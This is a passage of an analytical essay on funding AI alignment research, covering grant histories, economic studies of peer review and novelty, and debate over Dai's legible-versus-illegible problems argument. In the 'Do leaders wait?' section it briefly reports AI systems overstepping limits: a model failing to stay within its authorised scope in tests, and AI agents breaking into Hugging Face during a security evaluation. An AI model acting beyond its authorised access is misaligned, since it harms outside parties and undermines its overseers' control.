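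SFF also supported MIRI, which announced a new $563,000 award from the fund in the same update in which it called its main research program largely a failure. The award wasn't necessarily a bad decision, because a donor can lose faith in a project and still trust the people to find a better one.

### The large bets of 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now considers much larger grants and decides on them much faster than it did in 2016. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving describes the $160 million for Resolution as support for "scaling rigorous alignment research". Geoffrey Irving's leadership and the merger with Timaeus suggest that much of this research will be theoretical work on safety guarantees and on how models learn, but Resolution could also study other subjects.

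The $10 million for the mathematics institute mentioned earlier is an initial grant to Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The institute is mainly meant to bring talented people into the field, and the grant doesn't depend on a particular theorem or research question. Coefficient Giving approved it in 12 days, while a grant one-twentieth the size in 2016 involved 12 reviewers and 100 hours of one officer's time.

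The two grants aren't entirely comparable. In 2016, the funder was trying to judge an unfamiliar research program, while in 2026 it was mostly judging a person whose ability other mathematicians had already confirmed. But the funder had trouble judging more than mathematical ability at MIRI. The paper on self-checking software impressed the reviewers, but they disagreed about whether it mattered for AI safety. Tsimerman's Fields Medal is excellent evidence that he can recognise good mathematics and attract good mathematicians, but weaker evidence that the institute will choose problems whose solutions make AI systems safer.

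Neither organisation has had time to produce results, and nothing Coefficient Giving has announced about them counts as value specification. Moral philosophers may find it harder to win support so quickly, because no prize in their field would reassure an AI funder as much.

### Was the problem a lack of good work or a lack of judges?

| Attempt | Who judged | Main evidence | What it produced | Verdict so far |
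|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI grants, 2016–17 | Advisers, outside reviewers and funder's staff | Five results, then one more review | Theory, including logical induction | Funder doubtful, but gave more |
| MIRI grants, 2019–20 | A committee | Not public | Some public theory; most work private | MIRI called its main program largely a failure |
| Contest on eliciting latent knowledge | Specialists on the problem | Finished proposals | 56 paid entries | Better than expected, but few new approaches |
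| Refine | The program's organiser | Participants' work over three months | Early research agendas | Too short to score |
| Manifund's grant to Timaeus | Four individuals | Knowledge of the people and the field | An organisation that later attracted funding | A success, according to Manifund |
| Resolution and Tsimerman's institute | Coefficient Giving's grantmakers | Mainly the leaders' records | No results yet | Too early |

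A shortage of judges best explains the difficulties in 2016. The funder could find people who understood the logic and people who had thought hard about AI risk, but very few who were strong in both. Hiring more reviewers of either type wouldn't have fixed this. MIRI's later program is the clearest case of the work itself failing, though Soares was unsure why it failed, so another team might have succeeded. The contest had good judges and a good method of judging, but it was limited by how many new ideas people could produce in a few weeks.

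SFF's process is harder to judge, because it can fund both good and bad outliers, and scoring it would require a complete record of its grants. The 60 projects in the UK institute's Alignment Project are too recent to score. Funders could make later judgements easier by writing down what they expect before they pay. Open Philanthropy partly did this in 2016, when it said a renewal after two years would probably require a stronger case for MIRI's theory, impressive results in machine learning or some other new benefit. It didn't return to that test in the explanations it published in 2019 and 2020.

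None of these attempts paid mainly for research on what an AI system should value. The closest case with a known outcome is Becker's $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. MIRI's record isn't a reasonable basis for a funder's doubts about value specification, because it comes from people working on different questions.

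## What do studies of funding in other sciences show?

Alignment funders have only a handful of finished conceptual grants to learn from. Biomedical funders have made well over 100,000 grants with countable results, and economists have used records of those grants to study how grant terms and reviewers affect research.

### Longer grants that tolerate early failure

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research, to pay for three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the grant and strongly advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results in time. Within four years he had good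 evidence that the method worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso ask whether better funding terms would lead more scientists to take such gambles. *Incentives and Creativity* (2009, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011) compares standard NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit.

| | Standard NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
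|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3–5 years | 5 years, typically renewed at least once |
| What the funder chooses | A project with defined deliverables | A person, who can change direction |
| Feedback | Varies in depth | Detailed, from leading scientists |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Money stops | Two more years of support |

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) still judges its investigators, but mostly later. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the rest at the second. Strong results improved an investigator's chances of renewal only at the second review.

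The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended on grants such as the NIH's. Removing people with no good match in the other group left 417 scientists. HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The groups' output hardly differed for the first three years, and the gap appeared only after four or five.

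HHMI doesn't appoint people at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled its investigators in earlier successes, funding and other respects. They then compared how much each group's output changed. This removes fixed differences in talent, but the result would still be biased if HHMI's judges could spot scientists who were about to do their best work.

Azoulay and colleagues consider this less likely because HHMI investigators also had more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had published before. A committee that only picked rising stars shouldn't produce more failures. But people who publish more papers will also have more flops, which weakens this evidence. In roughly comparable estimates, total output rose by 25–26% and flops by 31–37%, so flops per paper rose by only about 4–9%.

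HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar. Since their grants differed in money, length, freedom and feedback all at once, the study can't show which of these mattered. A fellowship in value specification could copy the length and freedom quite easily, but detailed feedback would be harder to provide because few people know the subject.

According to the theory behind the study, it is best to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. This differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which flat pay is better for work that is hard to measure. A funder who rewards long-term success must eventually be able to recognise it.

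### How reviewers score novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers was randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases and rated each one's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. This produced 2,130 scores.

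A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The novelty measure was based on the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In the 689 evaluation scores with enough background data, moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by about 2.7 points. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for the drop. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised scores.

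The random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because nobody can make a proposal more novel without also changing other things about it. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for topic, length, the author's publications and other features, but they had no measure of true quality, so they couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

Random assignment does show how a reviewer's expertise affects the score. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal rated it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, probably because they noticed more problems. This complicates the case for specialist reviewers. If moral philosophers judge the value-conflict project while generalists judge the probe project, the value-conflict project could lose points merely because its reviewers understand it better.

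A funder could correct for this by comparing each score with that reviewer's average. But if the philosophers read only proposals on values, the correction would also hide any real difference in quality between the two subjects. The correction would work better if every reviewer read some proposals of both kinds.

The experiment also provides a rough check on the invented correlations in the earlier selection calculation. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in scores, or about 20% after correcting for chance. This implies that one reviewer's score correlates at about 0.45 with the average score of a very large panel drawn from the same pool. Its correlation with a proposal's true value can't be higher than that, and is probably lower because the whole panel may share a mistake. The earlier figure of 0.8 for measurable projects therefore seems too high for a single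 reviewer, unless alignment projects with a metric are much easier to judge than medical ones.

Averaging more scores doesn't help if reviewers all undervalue novel work. The reviewers didn't disagree more about highly novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so a funder couldn't find promising outliers by looking for split opinions.

### How long novel papers take to gain recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied research articles from 2001 across all the sciences in Web of Science, a citation database. They looked for pairs of journals in an article's references that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave each new pair a weight based on how different the two journals were:

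novelty = Σ (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Two journals have high similarity when papers tend to cite each of them alongside the same other journals. An article with two new pairs, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.4, would score 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. One of the study's examples is a paper that showed how a common epilepsy drug acts on cells and suggested a use for it against cancer. The paper cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 possible pairs were new.

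According to a summary in Social Science Space (2016), highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1% in their field and year. That would raise an ordinary paper's chance from 1% to about 1.4%, so nearly all novel papers would still miss the top group. Novel papers also varied more in how often they were cited, and they did worse than other papers when Wang and colleagues counted only citations from the first few years. The extra citations came mainly from other fields.

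These results come from comparing published papers, without random assignment. If reviewers are harder on novel work, the novel papers that get published may be unusually good, which would make novelty look more valuable than it is. The measure also counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years, so it slightly favors successful ideas. Wang and colleagues tested whether their main results depended on this requirement.

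References are an imperfect guide to new ideas because they show what a paper drew on rather than what it contributed. A paper on the value-conflict project might score highly just for citing machine-learning and philosophy journals together, even if its principle was centuries old.

The delay in recognition still matters to funders. If they judged a three-year study of value conflicts by its citations when it ended, they would be judging it when novel work tends to look worst.

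### Do review scores predict results?

The best evidence that grant reviewers can identify productive research comes from a 2015 paper in *Science*, in which two economists analysed 137,215 NIH project grants from 1980 to 2008. NIH panels give applications percentile scores, and lower scores are better. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the research.

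They included only funded grants, so high scores couldn't predict success merely because they led to funding. They also compared applications that the same panel judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. The scores still predicted results, which suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV. Lars Lefgren, an economist at Brigham Young University, said in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

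The design can't show what the NIH missed by rejecting applications. If panels turned down most of the very novel proposals, their scores could still predict results well among the projects they funded. Citations may also reflect a scientist's reputation, though the controls for experience and institution should reduce this problem.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall analyzed only the 102,740 grants in the same data that scored in the best 20%, arguing that the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. A random grant with above-median citations had a better score than a random grant with below-median citations 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants in the top two percentiles clearly stood out for citations, and 17% of grants with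 the best possible score produced no citations.

The two analyses are compatible. A 15% difference in average citations is worth having for an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it is small compared with the differences between individual grants. It therefore hardly helps a panel choose between two good applications.

Fang and colleagues also understate how well reviewers judge the full pool of applicants, because they left out most of the weaker applications that reviewers can easily recognise. Their result implies a correlation of about 0.09 between score and output. If scores and output followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of about 0.19 across all applicants would shrink to about 0.09 among the best fifth. Even 0.19 is far below 0.8, but citations are a noisy measure of scientific value, so reviewers may be better at judging that value than at predicting citations.

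Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick out the best 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery or according to the agency's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programs. In alignment, a lottery would help the value-conflict project only if that project passed the first screening. If 100 proposals passed and the funder could afford 20, each would have a 20% chance, and the probe project's clear target would no longer give it an advantage. But if reviewers rejected most proposals about values in the first screening, the preference for measurable projects would remain.

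### What carries over to alignment

Results would probably be delayed in alignment research too. Even Schmidt Sciences' three-year grants are shorter than the time HHMI investigators took to pull ahead. A funder who tried longer grants for conceptual work and checked after three years might wrongly conclude that the longer grants made no difference. But if companies decide within the next few years how advanced AI systems will treat conflicting values, a principle that becomes convincing in year five may come too late.

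The HHMI results are much weaker evidence for giving long grants to newcomers, because HHMI looked for scientists who had their own research agenda and a major paper without their mentor's name on it. Few people who want to start in value specification have a similar record.

A more basic difference is how people find out who was right. Capecchi's reviewers thought his method wouldn't work, and his experiments showed it did. No similar experiment could show that an AI system should look for a compromise between parents who disagree about religion. Researchers can test whether a principle contradicts itself, whether a model can follow it, and whether parents accept it after thinking it over. A principle could pass all three tests and still be unfair to children, who had no say.

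Citations don't solve this problem, because a moral argument can be cited often for being influential, provocative or obviously wrong. HHMI could be lenient at the first review because it expected better evidence by the second. A funder of value specification that copied HHMI's schedule might be nearly as unsure at the second review as at the first.

### A bias against novelty is not a bias against unmeasurable work

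Novel projects can be easy to check, and familiar ones can be hard to check:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Capecchi's gene targeting | A new theory of what AI systems owe future generations |
| **Familiar** | A deception probe built with standard methods | Another essay defending majority rule |

Boudreau and colleagues tested how reviewers treat novel work, and Wang and colleagues tested how quickly other scientists cite it. Neither study compared measurable work with unmeasurable work. If alignment funders have a similar bias against novelty, it could hurt an unusual experiment more than the value-conflict project, which addresses an old question.

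The HHMI study comes closer because it compares standard NIH grants, which require defined deliverables, with HHMI appointments, which don't. But Azoulay and colleagues measured success by citations, so their results concern work that is hard to plan in advance, not work that is still hard to judge once it is done.

An alignment funder could directly test for a bias against unmeasurable work by adapting Boudreau's experiment. Applicants would write two versions of each proposal, identical except that one adds a benchmark that specialists consider irrelevant to the project's value. Each reviewer would see only one version of any proposal, chosen at random. If the versions with a benchmark scored higher, reviewers would be rewarding measurability itself.

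About 90 scores would give the funder an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, if scores varied about as much as they did in Boudreau's experiment after allowing for differences between proposals and reviewers. Six people could provide these scores by reading 15 proposals each, though a larger group would better represent the field's reviewers.

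## Does solving visible problems do harm while obscure ones stay open?

A funder could do harm even by backing only successful projects, if an argument that Wei Dai published in November 2025 is right. The argument is about what happens after researchers solve a safety problem, so it applies no matter how well the project trained them. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* uses "legible" for problems that company leaders and policymakers can see. This section uses "visible" instead, to avoid confusion with legible projects.

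### Dai's argument and his alternative

The argument has five steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an advanced AI system, or let others deploy one, while they can see that a safety problem remains open.
2. Other serious problems are obscure to them, because the problems are hard to understand or fall into a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy a system while these are unsolved.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings deployment forward.
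4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the obscure problems.
5. For someone mainly trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value.

Dai compares solving visible problems to making AI more capable, because both bring deployment closer. He recommends working on obscure problems instead, especially by making them visible. He thinks making a problem visible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution. He ranks it above trying to solve an obscure problem directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

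Suppose researchers will solve a visible problem in 2032 and an obscure one in 2034. Extra funding could either help them solve the visible problem two years earlier or make the obscure one visible.

| Use of the extra funding | If leaders wait for visible problems | If leaders deploy in 2030 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deployment in 2032, two years before the obscure problem is solved | Both problems open |
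| Solve the visible problem by 2030 | Deployment in 2030, four years before the obscure problem is solved | Only the obscure problem open |
| Make the obscure problem visible | Deployment in 2034, with neither problem open | Both problems open |

If leaders would wait to deploy until the visible problem is solved, solving it early doubles the dangerous period. If they would deploy anyway, solving it early removes one of two dangers with no downside. If a second visible problem would have delayed deployment until 2032 anyway, solving the first one early changes nothing.

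### Do leaders wait?

One commenter doubted the first step, calling it the "halt assumption", and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems.

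Dai replied that the argument still works if it covers only problems "actually likely to gate deployment", meaning those that would make leaders hold back a system. His examples of highly visible problems include models that help people build bioweapons or say they want to cause human extinction. This restriction saves the argument, but a funder then has to know which problems leaders would wait to solve.

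A decision by OpenAI supports the first step. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's leaders held back a product in a very competitive market because they saw an open problem. If researchers now fix that problem, they may remove the main obstacle to release, whatever else is wrong with the model. But measurable work can also delay deployment when it reveals a fault, as these tests did.

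Anthropic's policy counts against the first step, that developers will wait if they can see an unsolved problem. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A visible problem might therefore still make the company wait, but only when it is well ahead.

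The two cases suggest that leaders wait for some visible problems to be solved, probably those where the fault is obvious and waiting has little downside. Neither case shows what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

Holding back a release doesn't prevent every danger, since a catastrophe could begin during training or testing. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

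The first step seems weakest for value specification. Dai says the argument occurred to him as he tried to understand why he felt bad about Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in alignment. A commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor statement of how its model should behave, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with worse values. This is a good objection, since few leaders would delay a model because nobody had settled how it should treat parents who disagree about religion. Answering that question is therefore unlikely to hasten deployment.

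### Do the other problems stay obscure?

Many readers asked Dai for examples of obscure problems. He at first declined to give any, because he thought most people would dismiss a real example as unimportant, but he later published the list discussed earlier. One commenter worried that the more visible problems might usually be the more important ones. In that case, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. Dai's argument can't settle this, because it provides no way to tell whether an obscure problem is important.

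According to a commenter who mostly agrees with Dai, many technical researchers expect the faults of AI systems to become obvious to everyone as the systems grow more capable, so they see less need to persuade leaders and more need to have solutions ready. They also think many technical problems are still obscure to executives and policymakers. If they are right, Dai's reasoning supports a lot of ordinary technical safety research.

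Another commenter suggested that most philosophical problems could wait until people had built a corrigible AI system, meaning one that accepts correction. But the commenter added that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the system, and public pressure could lead them to replace right answers with wrong ones. Even if people postponed research on values, they would still need a fair way to make those decisions.

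### Does visible work help with the rest?

In Dai's paraphrase, Paul Christiano counters that some obscure problems, such as supervising systems much more capable than people, may require knowledge that researchers can gain only by aligning current models. Dai questions how strong this dependency is and would ask Christiano to consider even more obscure problems.

Other commenters thought that visible problems are easier to solve because people can demonstrate them in experiments. Dai's comparison assumes that visible and obscure problems are equally tractable, so it leaves out this advantage, which could outweigh the harm of earlier deployment. Failed attempts can also help, because policymakers have a better reason to be cautious if defences against attacks on AI models keep breaking.

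John Wentworth, who also criticises easy research in his selection model, worries less that progress on visible problems will make leaders overconfident than that it often makes obscure problems worse. His main example is training models on human feedback. The history of that technique is a better test than invented dates.

### Ngo's account of "pragmatic" alignment

In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more capable. His term "pragmatic alignment" covers people who justified projects by their expected consequences and almost never called out others who misused such arguments. His evidence comes from three companies:

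- At OpenAI, Christiano and others used human feedback to train language models, which they saw as a step towards supervising stronger systems. Raters preferred one such model to another with over 100 times as many parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Some safety researchers also joined WebGPT, a project to let models browse the internet, on the theory that this would make them more honest. It was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.
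- At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, helped start the company's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said that a real chatbot needed this kind of training.
- Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company was creating a capable assistant in order to have something to align.

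This is good evidence that the same work served both safety and commerce, but it doesn't show how much later the products would have appeared without that work. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. The comparison between the two models may also exaggerate the benefit of human feedback, because the smaller model had probably learned the raters' tastes. Ngo conceded in the comments that allowing for this could shrink the difference a lot. One commenter guessed that the safety community had sped up AI by at most two to four years, but offered no data.

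Ngo argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. He isn't confident that faster progress was bad for the world. Some of his account relies on his memory, and he withdrew a claim about Dario Amodei after readers supplied contrary evidence.

Human feedback was also a very legible project. The raters' preferences gave researchers a number they could raise quickly, and customers wanted nearly the same things as the raters. This overlap may be common. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, according to a commenter on Ngo's essay who had worked on the study. On those benchmarks, a higher score may mean only that the model is more capable.

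### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano and should change course if those choices had made things worse. He wasn't convinced that they had, since today's models mostly don't cause havoc and people can read much of their reasoning as ordinary text. He also thought it basically inevitable that progress on alignment makes AI more marketable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. Marks has an interest in defending this work, but Ngo's answer doesn't refute him. Ngo thinks that most of what went better than expected was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. If so, it is as hard to prove that the work did net harm as to prove that it helped.

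Two commenters, Lukas and Tom, disagreed about what to compare the field's record with. Lukas thought alignment is better at today's level of capability than it would have been without the safety community. Tom accepted that the community as a whole probably hadn't made alignment worse, but thought it would have done better still if its members had refused to work on capabilities.

Another commenter, Raemon, applied Dai's argument to Ngo's history. Raemon argued that companies will eventually have to deal with visible problems, and that solving them sooner doesn't give anyone more time afterwards, whereas leaving them alone would give people more years to think about the obscure ones. The best reply was that Raemon had conflated two levels of visibility. A company may see a problem clearly enough to fix it long before governments and rival companies see it clearly enough to agree on a pause.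 The person who replied still accepted a weaker version of the argument, that companies will probably fix many visible problems anyway, so an extra researcher changes less there and better evidence about risks is worth more.

The fourth step of Dai's argument is also open to dispute, because some years may be more useful than others. One commenter argued that if AI becomes capable earlier, when there are fewer chips, its later progress will be slower. Researchers would then have more months to study nearly dangerous systems, the period when research and policy work may be easiest. Ngo is sceptical, partly because AI has attracted so much investment that a shortage of chips may not slow it much.

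Dai disagrees with Ngo about the cause of the field's mistakes. Ngo emphasises how money, prestige and closeness to power distort people's reasoning. Responding to an earlier essay in Ngo's series, Dai said Ngo gives too little weight to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy in general. His main example is MIRI, which he says planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and potentially just one philosopher. Dai argues that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that attempt.

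Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He added that the plan began with theory, so it could fail without doing much damage. Dai pointed to a plan from around 2013, said he could find no clear retraction of it, and cited what a former MIRI researcher had told him. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. But if Dai is right about the cause, a funder who moves money from experiments to theory could still support a dangerous strategy.

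### What would a funder or student do differently?

If Dai's argument holds fully, funders should stop paying for fixes to problems that are holding up deployment, but they could still support measurable projects that reveal new problems. For example, a deception probe that catches lies nobody had noticed gives leaders a reason to delay deployment, unlike a training method that removes the last known lies, which gives them a reason to go ahead. Researchers on the value-conflict project might start by showing leaders specific cases where a model's answer is unfair to some of the families, and only then propose a principle. A student would look for a problem that leaders don't yet recognise, and move on once leaders recognised it.

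Withholding ideas that would make AI more capable could hurt a researcher early in their career. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, said that in early 2023 his group had seen some easy ways to make language models more capable. It chose not to write them up and worked on theory instead. The group then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, although its funding has grown since the start of 2026. Kulveit argued that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Funders would struggle to reward such restraint, because an outsider can't distinguish a group that withheld a good idea from one that never had it.

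The events of 2026 fit a partial version of the argument best. For a given visible problem, let:

- h be the chance that leaders would wait for a solution;
- L be the loss from having less time for obscure problems if they do wait;
- B be the benefit of having solved the visible problem if they would have deployed anyway;
- S be whatever the work contributes to solving obscure problems, such as tools, evidence or credibility.

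The expected value of solving the visible problem early is then

(1 − h) × B + S − h × L

The work does more good than harm when h, the chance of leaders waiting, is below (B + S) / (B + L). If B and L are equal and S is zero, that threshold is 50%. If S is half as large as B, with B and L still equal, it rises to 75%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but a funder could ask applicants whether a company would delay a release over the problem, whether it would pay for the work anyway, and how closely the proposed metric follows a model's general capabilities. A student could ask the same questions before choosing a project, and might still pick a visible problem if companies have little reason to fix it or if the methods would help with obscure ones.

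If leaders never wait, Dai's argument gives a funder no reason to avoid visible problems, and solving one before deployment is a clear gain. The funder can go back to comparing projects by importance, tractability and how many people already work on them. Value specification would still do well on the last measure, since so few people work on it. A student interested in values would also have good reason to help the companies directly, because the companies will give their next models some values whether or not anyone has worked out which are best.
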